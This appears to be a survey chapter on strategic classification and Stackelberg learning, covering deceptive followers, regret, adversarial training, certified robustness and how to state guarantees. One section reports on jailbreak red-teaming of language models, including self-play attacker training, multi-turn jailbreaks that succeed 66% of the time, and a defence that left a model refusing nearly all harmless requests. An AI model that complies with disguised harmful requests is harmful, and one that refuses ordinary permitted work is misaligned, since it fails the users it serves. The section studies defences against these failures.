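All these methods assume that each response is a best response to the current classifier. But a follower who expects to face the learner again may accept a loss now to mislead it. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a follower who consistently behaves as if he had different payoffs.

Their example can be illustrated with a hypothetical marketplace that announces its probability of inspecting a sale. The marketplace earns 1 from an inspected sale and nothing otherwise. A seller earns 1 from an uninspected sale, 0 from an inspected one, and 0.1 if he sells elsewhere. He stays as long as the probability of inspection is at most 90%, so a marketplace that knows this inspects 90% of sales, and he earns 0.1 on average. Suppose instead that during the learning phase he leaves whenever the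 probability exceeds 10%, as if selling elsewhere earned him 0.9. The marketplace then learns to inspect 10% of sales, and his average rises to 0.9. If selling elsewhere earns him α, deception can multiply his payoff by nearly 1/α.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can compute the best payoffs to imitate in polynomial time. He can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her *maximin* value, the most she can guarantee whatever he does. The marketplace's maximin value is 0, so this guarantee does not protect it. In a zero-sum game, the maximin value equals what the leader gets from an honest follower, so the follower gains nothing by deceiving her.

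The marketplace's Stackelberg regret would not reveal the deception. Inspecting 10% of sales is the best commitment against the payoffs that the seller displays, so the regret calculated from his behaviour is zero. Anyone who estimates types from responses should therefore consider who benefits from the estimates. A loan applicant who gives up a loan to make his reach look small gains nothing when the next applicant faces a lower threshold, but a fraud ring with many accounts might.

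### Low regret and bad rounds

Even with honest best responses, low regret doesn't prevent bad decisions in individual rounds. Many of the roughly 520 mistakes in Hutton and colleagues' bound could fall in the first thousand rounds, when the learner still has little data. Good average performance over the following 9,000 rounds doesn't help if the first missed intrusion does irreparable damage.

The mistakes can also fall mostly on one type. Suppose a learner makes 250 more errors than the best fixed classifier over 10,000 rounds, an extra error rate of 2.5%. If all 250 fall on a type that accounts for 500 arrivals, the extra error rate for that type is 50%. The best fixed classifier may also make many errors on one type. In the two-budget example, a lender who uses the threshold of 0.6 in every round has no regret but misclassifies 20% of the applicants with the larger budget.

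In the table below, V and L are the VC and Littlestone dimensions when no one responds to the classifier, d is the number of features, k is the largest number of points anyone can reach, N is the number of candidate classifiers, G is the number of candidate graphs and T is the number of rounds. The rates leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Setting | What is known | What is learned | Rate |
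|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample (Zhang and Conitzer) | Original features; who can move where | Classifier | (induced VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε² examples |
| Fixed sample, linear classifiers (Sundaram and colleagues) | Original features; shared norm-based cost; each person's gain | Classifier | (d + 1 + log(1/δ)) / ε² examples |
| Fixed sample, graph (Cohen and colleagues) | Original features; graph | Classifier | V log k / ε² examples |
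| Trial deployments, perfect classifier exists (Cohen and colleagues) | Original features; list of graphs | Graph and classifier | (V log k + k log G) / ε people |
| Repeated, only negatives respond (Dong and colleagues) | General form of the costs | Linear classifier | Regret between √T and T^(3/4), in convex loss |
| Repeated, linear classifiers (Chen and colleagues) | Radius of movement | Linear classifier | Regret depends on the arrivals; up to T |
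| Repeated, separable with a margin (Ahmadi and others) | Manipulation costs, in the basic version | Linear classifier | Limited number of mistakes |
| Repeated, perfect classifier exists (Cohen and colleagues) | Graph; presented features | Classifier | L · k mistakes |
| Repeated, randomised (Hutton and colleagues) | Graph; presented features | Weights on N classifiers | Regret √(T log N) |
| Repeated, unknown manipulations (Shao and others) | Candidate classifiers | Classifier | At least of order N mistakes in the worst case |
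| Repeated, observable context (Balcan and colleagues) | List of types and their payoffs | Strategy for each context | Regret set by the Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension |

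## Neural networks and language models

In most of the games so far, the learner could compute the adversary's best response from a formula, a graph or a short list of options. The learner usually can't do this with a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. Instead, it has to simulate the adversary with a search that may not find the best response.

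### What a weak attack hides

*Adversarial training* is the standard way to make such a network harder to fool. The learner chooses the weights w, and an attacker who wants any error then changes each image x into some x′ within a radius r. In each training step, a program looks for a damaging x′ by following the slope of the loss, and the learner adjusts w to classify the result correctly. Write x̂ for the version that the search finds. Since x̂ is only one of the permitted versions,

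E[error(w, x̂, y)] ≤ E[max over permitted x′ of error(w, x′, y)]

The right side is the strategic risk, and the left side is what an experimenter measures. The measured error rate under attack is therefore a lower limit on the true error rate, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true accuracy. Training reduces the left side, but the left side can also fall because the search has become worse at finding errors.

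*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After training against an attack that takes a single step, one network classified 94.2% of images correctly under that attack, 0% under a stronger attack that takes many steps, and 75.4% when the images were unaltered. An attacker can leave an image alone, so the worst-case accuracy could not have been above 75.4%. The score of 94.2% was therefore enough to show that the one-step attack was making images easier to classify.

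### Different losses for attacker and learner

Robey and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss function. Since the number of errors changes in jumps, most adversarial training replaces it with the cross-entropy, −log(probability given to the correct class), for both players. Suitably scaled, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so a learner who minimizes it also limits the errors. But an attacker who maximizes it may not cause any errors.

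Suppose the attacker can bring about either of two outcomes with ten classes:

| Outcome | Correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and fails, although B would have fooled the network. Robey and colleagues have him maximise the margin instead:

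margin = score of a wrong class − score of the correct class

The attacker searches once for each wrong class and keeps the x′ with the largest margin. If the true maximum margin is positive, the x′ that attains it fools the network; otherwise, no permitted change does. The learner still minimises cross-entropy, computed at the x′ the attacker found. Because the two sides optimise different objectives, the training game is non-zero-sum, even though the underlying contest over errors is zero-sum.

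With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^margin), which rises with the margin, so the same x′ maximises both. The objection doesn't apply to a spam filter or a loan classifier with two labels if the search finds the true maximum. With more classes, the margin attack removes one of the two causes of weak attacks, but the search can still stop at a local maximum.

Robey and colleagues tested each trained network with five attacks. A network's accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, so the table gives the lowest of the five accuracies. The best checkpoint is the saved version that did best on held-out data during training.

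| Attack used in training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| Ten steps, cross-entropy | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| Ten steps, MART (a refined variant) | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| Ten steps, margin | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| Twenty steps, margin | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Margin training almost eliminates robust overfitting, the decline in robustness late in training. A learner who saves the best checkpoint gains very little from margin training, and nothing over MART with the same number of steps. The margin attack runs nine searches per image, one for each wrong class.

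In tests on nine leading networks from 2021 to 2023, 30 steps of the margin attack gave accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. The best of these networks classified 70.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack, so its true worst-case error rate was at least 29.3%. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the argument for separate losses and describes the resulting robustness as competitive rather than record-setting.

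### A language model that attacks itself

A language model produces a written response to a written prompt. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to jailbreak it by disguising those requests so that it complies. There are far too many possible prompts to search one by one, so recent work trains a second player to write them.

In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single model plays both sides under different instructions. The attacker moves first and rewrites a harmful or harmless request so that it is harder to judge. The defender sees the new prompt and responds, but neither side sees the other's private reasoning. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then judges the exchange, and the defender receives

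- h if its response is harmless, and −h if it is harmful
- f if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and −f if it does the opposite

The attacker receives the negative of the total, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. This discourages the defender from refusing everything. Both sides also get a reward for keeping to a set format, and the attacker gets another for preserving the intent of the original request.

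The table shows how Liu and colleagues' training changed five models. The first two results columns give the share of disguised harmful prompts in each of two test collections that got a harmful response. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Failures, WildJailbreak | Failures, WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
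| Qwen2.5, 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 36.5% → 24.5% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.3% → 17.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 16.9% → 8.0% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 23.7% → 9.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 47.8% → 13.8% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 95% matches Llama's result on undisguised requests, where failures fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The proportional reductions are smaller on disguised requests, which are the harder test.

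Only part of the improvement comes from the game. For the 14B model, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. Its failure rate on WildJailbreak was 50.5%, so training on fixed attacks accounts for about 24 of the 37 percentage points of improvement, and the adapting attacker accounts for the other 13. On a third collection of disguised prompts, the two defenders had nearly equal failure rates, 10.4% and 10.6%.

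The game produced a more varied attacker. One tactic accounted for 86% of the attacks when the defender stayed fixed, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when both sides learned. A simulated attacker that keeps repeating one tactic is a poor approximation of a best response, and a defender trained only against it may learn little about other attacks.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained model against automated attackers that adapt to it. The 14B model's failure rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% against an attacker that refines its prompt after each failure. It fell only from 76% to 66%, or five fewer failures on 50 harmful tasks, against one that spreads a request over several turns of conversation. The training game had a single turn, so it never included this kind of attack. Judges other than WildGuard scored both tests, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned to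 satisfy WildGuard. Like the image results, these failure rates are lower limits on what a better attacker could achieve.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that, if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe. In the proof, an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. If some prompt got an unsafe response, an attacker could send it every time, so the defender's score at equilibrium could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium.

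This proof applies to the rewards used in training only if h is larger than f. The reward is h − f for refusing a harmless prompt and f − h for giving a harmful response to a prompt that looks harmless. If f were larger, the harmful response would get a higher reward than the refusal.

The proof also relies on a defender that is free to refuse everything. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the extra training rewards as limits on what each side may do, and state that the theorem then holds unchanged. But one of these limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the defender used in the proof. The argument can be repaired by assuming that some permitted defender responds safely to every prompt and still answers the harmless ones, but this assumes that the model training is supposed to find exists.

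Without this limit, a model can satisfy the theorem's conclusion and still be useless. Liu and colleagues compared their method with another form of adversarial training, which eliminated nearly all harmful responses from Llama 3.1 but also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

According to the appendix, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no prompt would get a response that the judge considers harmful, but the 14B model still fails on 37% of the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak, so training didn't reach one. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025), the summary of a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, says that the defender has theoretical guarantees against any adversarial prompt, without mentioning that they hold only at an equilibrium. Even at an equilibrium, "safe" would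 mean that the reward model rates the response as safe, so the guarantee could be no better than that model's judgement.

Language models usually choose their responses partly at random, but Liu and colleagues' theorem limits only the average reward for each prompt, as *MAGIC* (2026) points out. If safe responses score 1 and unsafe ones −1, a model that responds unsafely half the time averages 0 and meets the condition. At an equilibrium, this could happen only on prompts that the attacker never sends, because on the others the defender would gain by dropping the unsafe responses. Real users may well send prompts that the attacker never sends. *MAGIC* models the exchange as a sequential game in which the defender moves after the attacker, and states that every response the equilibrium defender might give is then safe. A trained model has this property only if training has found the equilibrium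 defender.

### Who moves first, and what each side wants

In each exchange with a language model, the attacker moves first by writing a prompt, and the model responds. But the developer fixes the model's weights before the exchange, so the developer leads in the choice of model, as in the other Stackelberg games. Balcan and colleagues treat the provider as the leader in red-teaming, the search for a model's weaknesses. In their description, providers deploy a model and users then look for adversarial uses. They cite Liu and colleagues for this, along with Shivadekar's *Red Teaming LLMs: A Stackelberg Game Approach to AI Safety* (2025). If the game is exactly zero-sum and has a Nash equilibrium, the developer gets the same result whether it moves first or second.

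*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* treats the exchange between an attacker and a language model as a game with several moves. The attacker extends and tests prompts with a search that branches from earlier attempts. At each point, the model accepts, rejects or redirects, and the game ends in a safe interaction, a blocked attacker or a jailbreak. The paper interprets the defender's behaviour as a local Stackelberg response, so it is more an analysis of the game than a training method.

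Paulus and others (2025) drop the zero-sum assumption in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They train an attacker model and a defender model together, with different objectives. They base the models' rewards on comparisons between pairs of outputs, which they expect to be harder to exploit than scoring each output separately. They report that the resulting defender is both more helpful and more resistant to attack. Separate objectives avoid a problem that doesn't arise with images. If the defender's reward also measures helpfulness, an attacker that receives the exact negative of that reward can gain by provoking unhelpful answers, which doesn't help anyone find harmful ones.

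The same approach can train a safety filter that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Liu and colleagues cite DuoGuard (Deng and others, 2025), which trains a safety classifier and an attack generator against each other in repeated rounds. This is close to the original spam problem, except that the simulated spammer is a language model.

### One attacker or several

Liu and colleagues train against one learned attacker and put no prior over attacker types. Paulus and others also use a single attacker model. Liu and colleagues' closest equivalent to a prior is their mix of training requests, half harmful and half harmless. This mix amounts to a fixed belief about what share of users are malicious, but they chose it to balance the training, not to match the users of any real system.

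In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the prior with a set of preference distributions. Their learner is a language model that trains on people's preferences between responses, and their follower picks the worst distribution within a distance ε of the recorded one. The distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that the learner's regret is at most proportional to ε within this set. The result protects against mistaken preference labels but doesn't cover users who write hostile prompts.

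The lack of a prior matters because one model can fail at very different rates against different attackers. After self-play, Liu and colleagues' 14B model fails on 1% of plain harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, 10.8% of tasks against the attacker that refines its prompts, and 66% against the one that uses several turns. The average failure rate would be 2.5% if these three types made up 90%, 9% and 1% of attackers, but 19.7% if they made up 50%, 25% and 25%.

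Balcan and colleagues do allow for several known types, and suggest that the domain in which a developer deploys a model may help to predict the kind of attack. Besides their online results, they give a method for learning from past pairs of contexts and attacker types, though they don't apply it to a language model:

1. Keep every candidate function from contexts to types that fits all the past pairs.
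2. In a new context, list the types that the remaining functions predict.
3. Play the strategy whose worst loss over those types is smallest, where loss means the shortfall from the best strategy against the true type.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is above a chosen level γ in at most a share ε of new contexts. Apart from constants, the number of examples this takes is at most

(D · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

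Here D measures how many contexts the candidate functions can leave in doubt, counting only those where the doubt could make the learner lose more than γ. As in the online results, one candidate function must always give the correct type, so the context has to determine the type completely. A public chatbot doesn't meet this condition if a curious teenager and a professional criminal can reach it through the same page.

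## Stating the guarantee and checking what it covers

A claim about a classifier's error rate is incomplete unless it describes the people who respond to the classifier. A full statement has this form:

The guarantee is an upper bound on the error rate that holds with a given confidence over the training data. It covers adversaries of specified types, with a specified amount of knowledge about the classifier and specified costs.

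Suppose 70% of the lender's applicants can raise their scores by 0.1 and the other 30% by 0.3, and applicants are qualified if they start at 0.5 or above. The lender tests its threshold of 0.6 on 1,000 past cases that it didn't use to choose the threshold. It simulates how each applicant would respond with a budget of 0.3 and counts 200 errors, a rate of 20%. For a fixed classifier and n independent cases, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the lender can state that the error rate is at most 23.9% for applicants who can add 0.3, know the threshold, and raise their scores only if it gets them accepted.

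The confidence level accounts only for the chance that the sample of cases is unrepresentative. If applicants can really add 0.4, the guaranteed figure doesn't apply to them, even though a larger sample would make the lender more certain of it.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, prove a guarantee that comes close to this template. Their learner returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and makes an error when the set leaves out the correct label. It needs a list of possible responses, such as the best responses under several cost functions, and n past cases:

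1. For each case, apply every response on the list, and record the worst fit between the changed features and the correct label.
2. Find the smallest cut-off that at most a share α of these misfits exceed, after adding one imaginary failure to the count.
3. For a new case, return every label whose misfit is no higher than the cut-off.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the past cases, at most a share α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of new people can cause an error by using one of the responses on the list. For α = 10% and n = 1,000 past cases, this bound is 13.9% at 95% confidence.

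This is stricter than a limit on the error for each type. At a threshold of 0.7, the lender's error rate is 10% for either type. It refuses qualified people who start between 0.5 and 0.6 if they have the smaller budget, and accepts unqualified people who start between 0.4 and 0.5 if they have the larger one. Csillag and colleagues count both groups as failures, because some listed response would cause an error, so the failure rate is 20%.

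A prediction set that contains both labels is never wrong, but it doesn't help the lender decide what to do. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets when an operator retrains the predictor until the data stop changing. It proves that if the data can react strongly enough to the predictor, then for any method that uses a finite sample, there are environments where the method must either miss its error target or return all the labels.

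### Five meanings of "at most"

The table states five kinds of promise for the two-budget example. The regret figure is invented.

| Form | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the prior | At 0.6, 6% of decisions are wrong | Errors on one type; a different mix of types |
| Bound per type | At 0.6, the error is 0% for a budget of 0.1 and 20% for 0.3 | Types not on the list |
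| Worst case over a set | At 0.7, the error is at most 10% for any budget from 0.1 to 0.3 | Budgets outside the set |
| Equilibrium value | Committing to 0.6 gives an average error of 6% | Applicants who misjudge the threshold or respond inexactly |
| Regret | Over 10,000 rounds, the lender makes at most 250 more errors than a fixed threshold of 0.6 would | Which rounds and which types have the errors |

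Averaging over the types requires their probabilities, unlike taking the worst case. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* points out that economists call it risk when the probabilities are known and Knightian uncertainty when they aren't, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921.

Even a correct prior gives only the probabilities of types, not of the inputs each type will send. At a threshold of 0.6, the 20% error on the larger budget comes from the fifth of the population that starts between 0.3 and 0.5, all of whom get in every time. A fraudster with the same budget who invents an identity can choose to start at 0.4 and succeed 100% of the time. Against someone who can pick his starting point, the learner needs a limit that holds for every input, such as Roussillon and Loiseau's cap on each attacker type's expected gain.

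An equilibrium value also depends on how precisely people know the classifier. As in the earlier hidden-threshold example, a small misjudgment can cause many errors. If every applicant believes the threshold is 0.59 when it is 0.6, the average error rises from 6% to 10%.

Random commitments are especially fragile because the best one often leaves the follower indifferent between two responses. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, in almost all finite games where the best commitment must be random, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds that such commitments usually lose their value when the follower must estimate them from limited observations.

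In the earlier audit problem, the lender checks bank statements half the time and references half the time, which is just enough to deter the 60% of applicants who could forge one or the other. The remaining 40% forge payslips. Suppose each applicant has watched ten cases and takes the observed frequency of checks as the true probability. By chance, 38% of those who should be deterred see fewer than five checks of the document they could forge, so they forge it, and the share of forgers rises from 40% to about 63%. The lender can't add a safety margin for both documents, because its two probabilities already add up to 1. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* notes that zero-sum games don't have this problem, since the leader's payoff doesn't jump when the follower switches.

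The regret in the table raises the average error from 6% to at most 8.5%. Whether a learner can achieve low regret depends on what it sees after each round. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader that knows neither the types' payoffs nor their frequencies. If the leader learns each follower's type after the round, it can keep regret growing roughly as √T. If it sees only the follower's response, regret can be exponential in the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs, which for 32-bit numbers means on the order of 2^64. In the games that prove this, only a tiny region of commitments earns the leader anything, and all the commitments outside it produce the same response, so the leader can do little except try one region after another.

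### Rare, misweighted and missing types

An operator who has only an average can still derive limits from it. Let e_k be the error rate on type k and ε the average under the prior. No term in the average is negative, so p_k · e_k can't exceed ε, and

e_k ≤ ε / p_k

At a threshold of 0.6, this limit allows an error of up to 0.06/0.3 = 20% on applicants with the larger budget. The actual error on this group is also 20%, because applicants with the smaller budget contribute none. The limit is useless for any type whose share is no larger than ε. For example, a classifier with an average error of 6% could be wrong every time on a type that makes up 1% of cases.

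Some algorithms take advantage of this. In each stage, Bollini and colleagues' method sets aside types whose estimated probability is below its current error target, because learning how they respond would take too many rounds and ignoring them has little effect on average performance. This makes sense for a marketplace with many small frauds, but not for an operator who mainly fears one rare attacker.

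If the true shares are q_k instead of p_k, the average changes by Σ (q_k − p_k) · e_k. Since both sets of shares add up to 1, subtracting the lowest error from every e_k doesn't alter this sum. It follows that

change in the average ≤ ½ Σ |q_k − p_k| · (highest e_k − lowest e_k)

The first factor is the *total variation distance* between the two mixes, which here is the share of the population that would have to switch type to turn one mix into the other. If the true split is 30/70 instead of 70/30, the distance is 0.4. At a threshold of 0.6, the two types' errors differ by 0.2, so the average error can rise by at most 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. It rises by exactly that much, from 6% to 14%. At a threshold of 0.7, both types have the same error, so changing their shares doesn't affect the average.

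The mix may change in response to the classifier. Rios Insua and colleagues describe *structural* attackers, who change the conditions of the problem, for example by sending more spam to raise its share of all mail. Similarly, if many applicants with large budgets can pass a lender's threshold, more such people may apply. A prior that was accurate before deployment is then likely to be wrong in the direction that hurts the lender.

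Finally, suppose that a share η of people belong to a type that isn't on the list. In the worst case the classifier is always wrong about them, and the average becomes

(1 − η) · ε + η = ε + η(1 − ε)

For ε = 6% and η = 5%, this is 10.7%. Nobody can measure η in advance, but the operator can calculate how large it would have to be to push the average above a given limit. For a limit of 10%, the missing type would have to make up more than 4.3% of applicants, even if the lender got every one of them wrong.

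Guessing a specific unlisted budget gives a sharper figure. Applicants who can add 0.5 to their scores pass a threshold of 0.6 if they start at 0.1 or above, so the error on them is 40%. At a threshold of 0.7, it is 30%. If they make up 5% of applicants and the rest keep the 70/30 split, the average error is 7.7% at 0.6 and 11% at 0.7. The minimax threshold of 0.7 has a lower error on this type, but that error is still three times its 10% limit for the listed budgets.

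The list may also include the right type but with a slightly wrong predicted response. Csillag and colleagues show that the error then grows by at most the total variation distance between the predicted and true responses, averaged over people. If the lender predicts that someone's score will rise to exactly 0.600 and it rises to 0.601, the distance is 1 and the limit is uninformative, although the decision may well be the same. If people's final scores are spread evenly over a band 0.1 wide and the predicted band is off by 0.01, the distance is only 0.1. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend adding some randomness to simulated responses.

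### What a certified radius adds

Work on neural networks offers a guarantee that doesn't mention types. A classifier's *robust radius* at an input is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. Since this is hard to compute, researchers calculate a *certified radius*, which is never larger. *MACER* (2020) counts a decision as correct at radius r only if the label is right and the certified radius reaches r. The share of cases that fail this test is the certified error. For any type that can't move farther than r,

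strategic error on that type ≤ worst-case error within r ≤ certified error

The left inequality holds because the type's best response is one of the changes within r. The learner doesn't need to know what the type wants or how common it is.

A low strategic error doesn't imply a low worst-case error. At a threshold of 0.6, the lender makes no errors on applicants with a budget of 0.1. But a saboteur who could move any score by 0.1 would get all the qualified applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 refused, an error of 20%. The worst-case error is also 20% at a threshold of 0.5, so a lender who compared only worst-case errors would have no reason to choose 0.6 over 0.5, as with the saboteurs in the earlier lending example.

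Ehrenberg and colleagues measured a similar gap on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained against an attacker who wants any error classified 45.5% of images correctly under that attack. Against attackers who gain from only one particular wrong label for each true label, its accuracy ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.8%, compared with 93.1% for a network trained without attacks.

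*Randomised smoothing* is a common way to obtain a certificate. The learner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input many times and returns the most frequent label. If p₁ is a lower limit on that label's share and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is about 0.13. A certificate of this size covers someone who can change a score by 0.1, but not someone who can change it by 0.3.

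The certified radius has to measure distance in the same way as the attacker's limit. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies Euclidean radii of 0.05 and 0.15 over the features of network traffic that an attacker directly controls. It assumes an attacker who can change each of these features by up to 0.05. Changing many features together can move an input by a Euclidean distance of about 0.19 to 0.26, so the certificates don't fully cover the attacks it allows.

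A certificate also doesn't show that the decision is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier can certify an input that an attacker has already altered, and that a classifier that gives every input the same label would certify all of them. Suppose the lender accepts only applicants whose score is at least 0.1 above its threshold of 0.6, so that every acceptance comes with a radius of 0.1. This only raises the threshold to 0.7. Applicants then climb to 0.7, and an unqualified person who started at 0.4 and has the larger budget still gets in. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see certificates can rule out changes within the certified radius, which narrows the search.

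### Testing against simulated types

A test of strategic risk needs fresh cases with original features and correct labels, as well as a way to compute each type's response. It can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the classifier, including any random rule it uses, before looking at the test cases.
2. For each type, replace every case with that type's best response to this classifier. If types differ in their features or labels, use only cases of that type.
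3. Report the error rate for each type, split into wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals, and only then the average under the prior.
4. Repeat with higher and lower costs, other mixes of types, and at least one type that the learner didn't prepare for.

Exact calculation for the two-budget example gives the results that a large test would approach. The error rates for each type are in order of budget.

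| Change tested | Errors by type at 0.6 | Average at 0.6 | Errors by type at 0.7 | Average at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 20% | 6% | 10%, 10% | 10% |
| Both budgets 20% larger | 2%, 26% | 9.2% | 8%, 16% | 10.4% |
| Both budgets 20% smaller | 2%, 14% | 5.6% | 12%, 4% | 9.6% |
| Split of 30/70 | 0%, 20% | 14% | 10%, 10% | 10% |
| 5% can add 0.5 | 0%, 20%, 40% | 7.7% | 10%, 10%, 30% | 11% |

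The 0.6 threshold has the lower average in every row except the one with the reversed split. A lender that is fairly sure most applicants have the smaller budget should prefer 0.6, unless errors on the larger-budget group are particularly harmful.

Testing a classifier against a type of attacker it wasn't trained for is the step most likely to change a reviewer's mind. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained one network against attackers who want animals to pass for vehicles or vehicles for animals, and another against attackers who accept any error. Against the first kind of attacker, the first network was right 73.4% of the time and the second 67.4%. Against attackers who accept any error, the first network's accuracy fell to 33.4%, while the second's was 45.5%. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have chosen the first network, which loses more accuracy when the assumption about the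 attacker's goal is wrong.

A classifier with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n independent trials. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 trials without an error support a claim of "at most 1%" at 95% confidence, not a claim of zero. For a claim about 20 types at once, the bound is about 6/n, where n is the number of trials per type. Variations on one message don't count as independent trials. The claim covers only the simulated types and starting points drawn like those in the test. If the simulation relies on a search, a better attacker may still succeed more often.

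After deployment, the lender can detect some mistakes before any labels arrive. At a threshold of 0.6, it should see 16% of applicants at exactly 0.6, made up of the 10% who are qualified but had to climb and the 6% who are unqualified but got in. If the share is 24%, as it would be with the reversed split, the error is 14%. This calculation assumes that original scores are still spread evenly and that everyone can climb by at least 0.1, but it doesn't require knowing who repays.

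### A reviewer's checklist

1. What does each type want? Rios Insua and colleagues separate attackers who seek particular wrong decisions from those who try to make a system unusable and those who want information about it. A limit on errors doesn't protect against the theft of information.
2. How much does each type know? A result for attackers who can't see the classifier lapses once they can send it test cases.
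3. What can each type change? Besides features, this may include the starting point, the number of attempts and the attacker's share of the traffic. An attacker who can alter the training data is outside most of these guarantees.
4. Who estimated the costs, and did they measure the kind of people whom the claim covers?
5. Does a change in features also change the correct label? If so, check that the error rate uses the new label.
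6. Is the promised figure an average, a limit for each type, a worst case, an equilibrium value or a regret? If it is an average, ask for the errors on each type and the share of each type.
7. Does the figure depend on how people break ties or on their seeing the classifier exactly? Ask for it again with ties broken against the learner and with slightly wrong beliefs.
8. Does the training method find the best classifier or only a local optimum? The operator can't present the error of a local optimum as the equilibrium value.
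9. Which observation would make the operator withdraw the claim? Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that their bound survives changes in costs as long as the new costs stay within the uncertainty set. But deployment can itself move costs out of the set. Alhanouti and colleagues describe college applicants who use online services to study the profiles of students admitted the year before. The operator should name a date for re-estimating costs, and a signal, such as too many scores at the threshold, that would bring the date forward.
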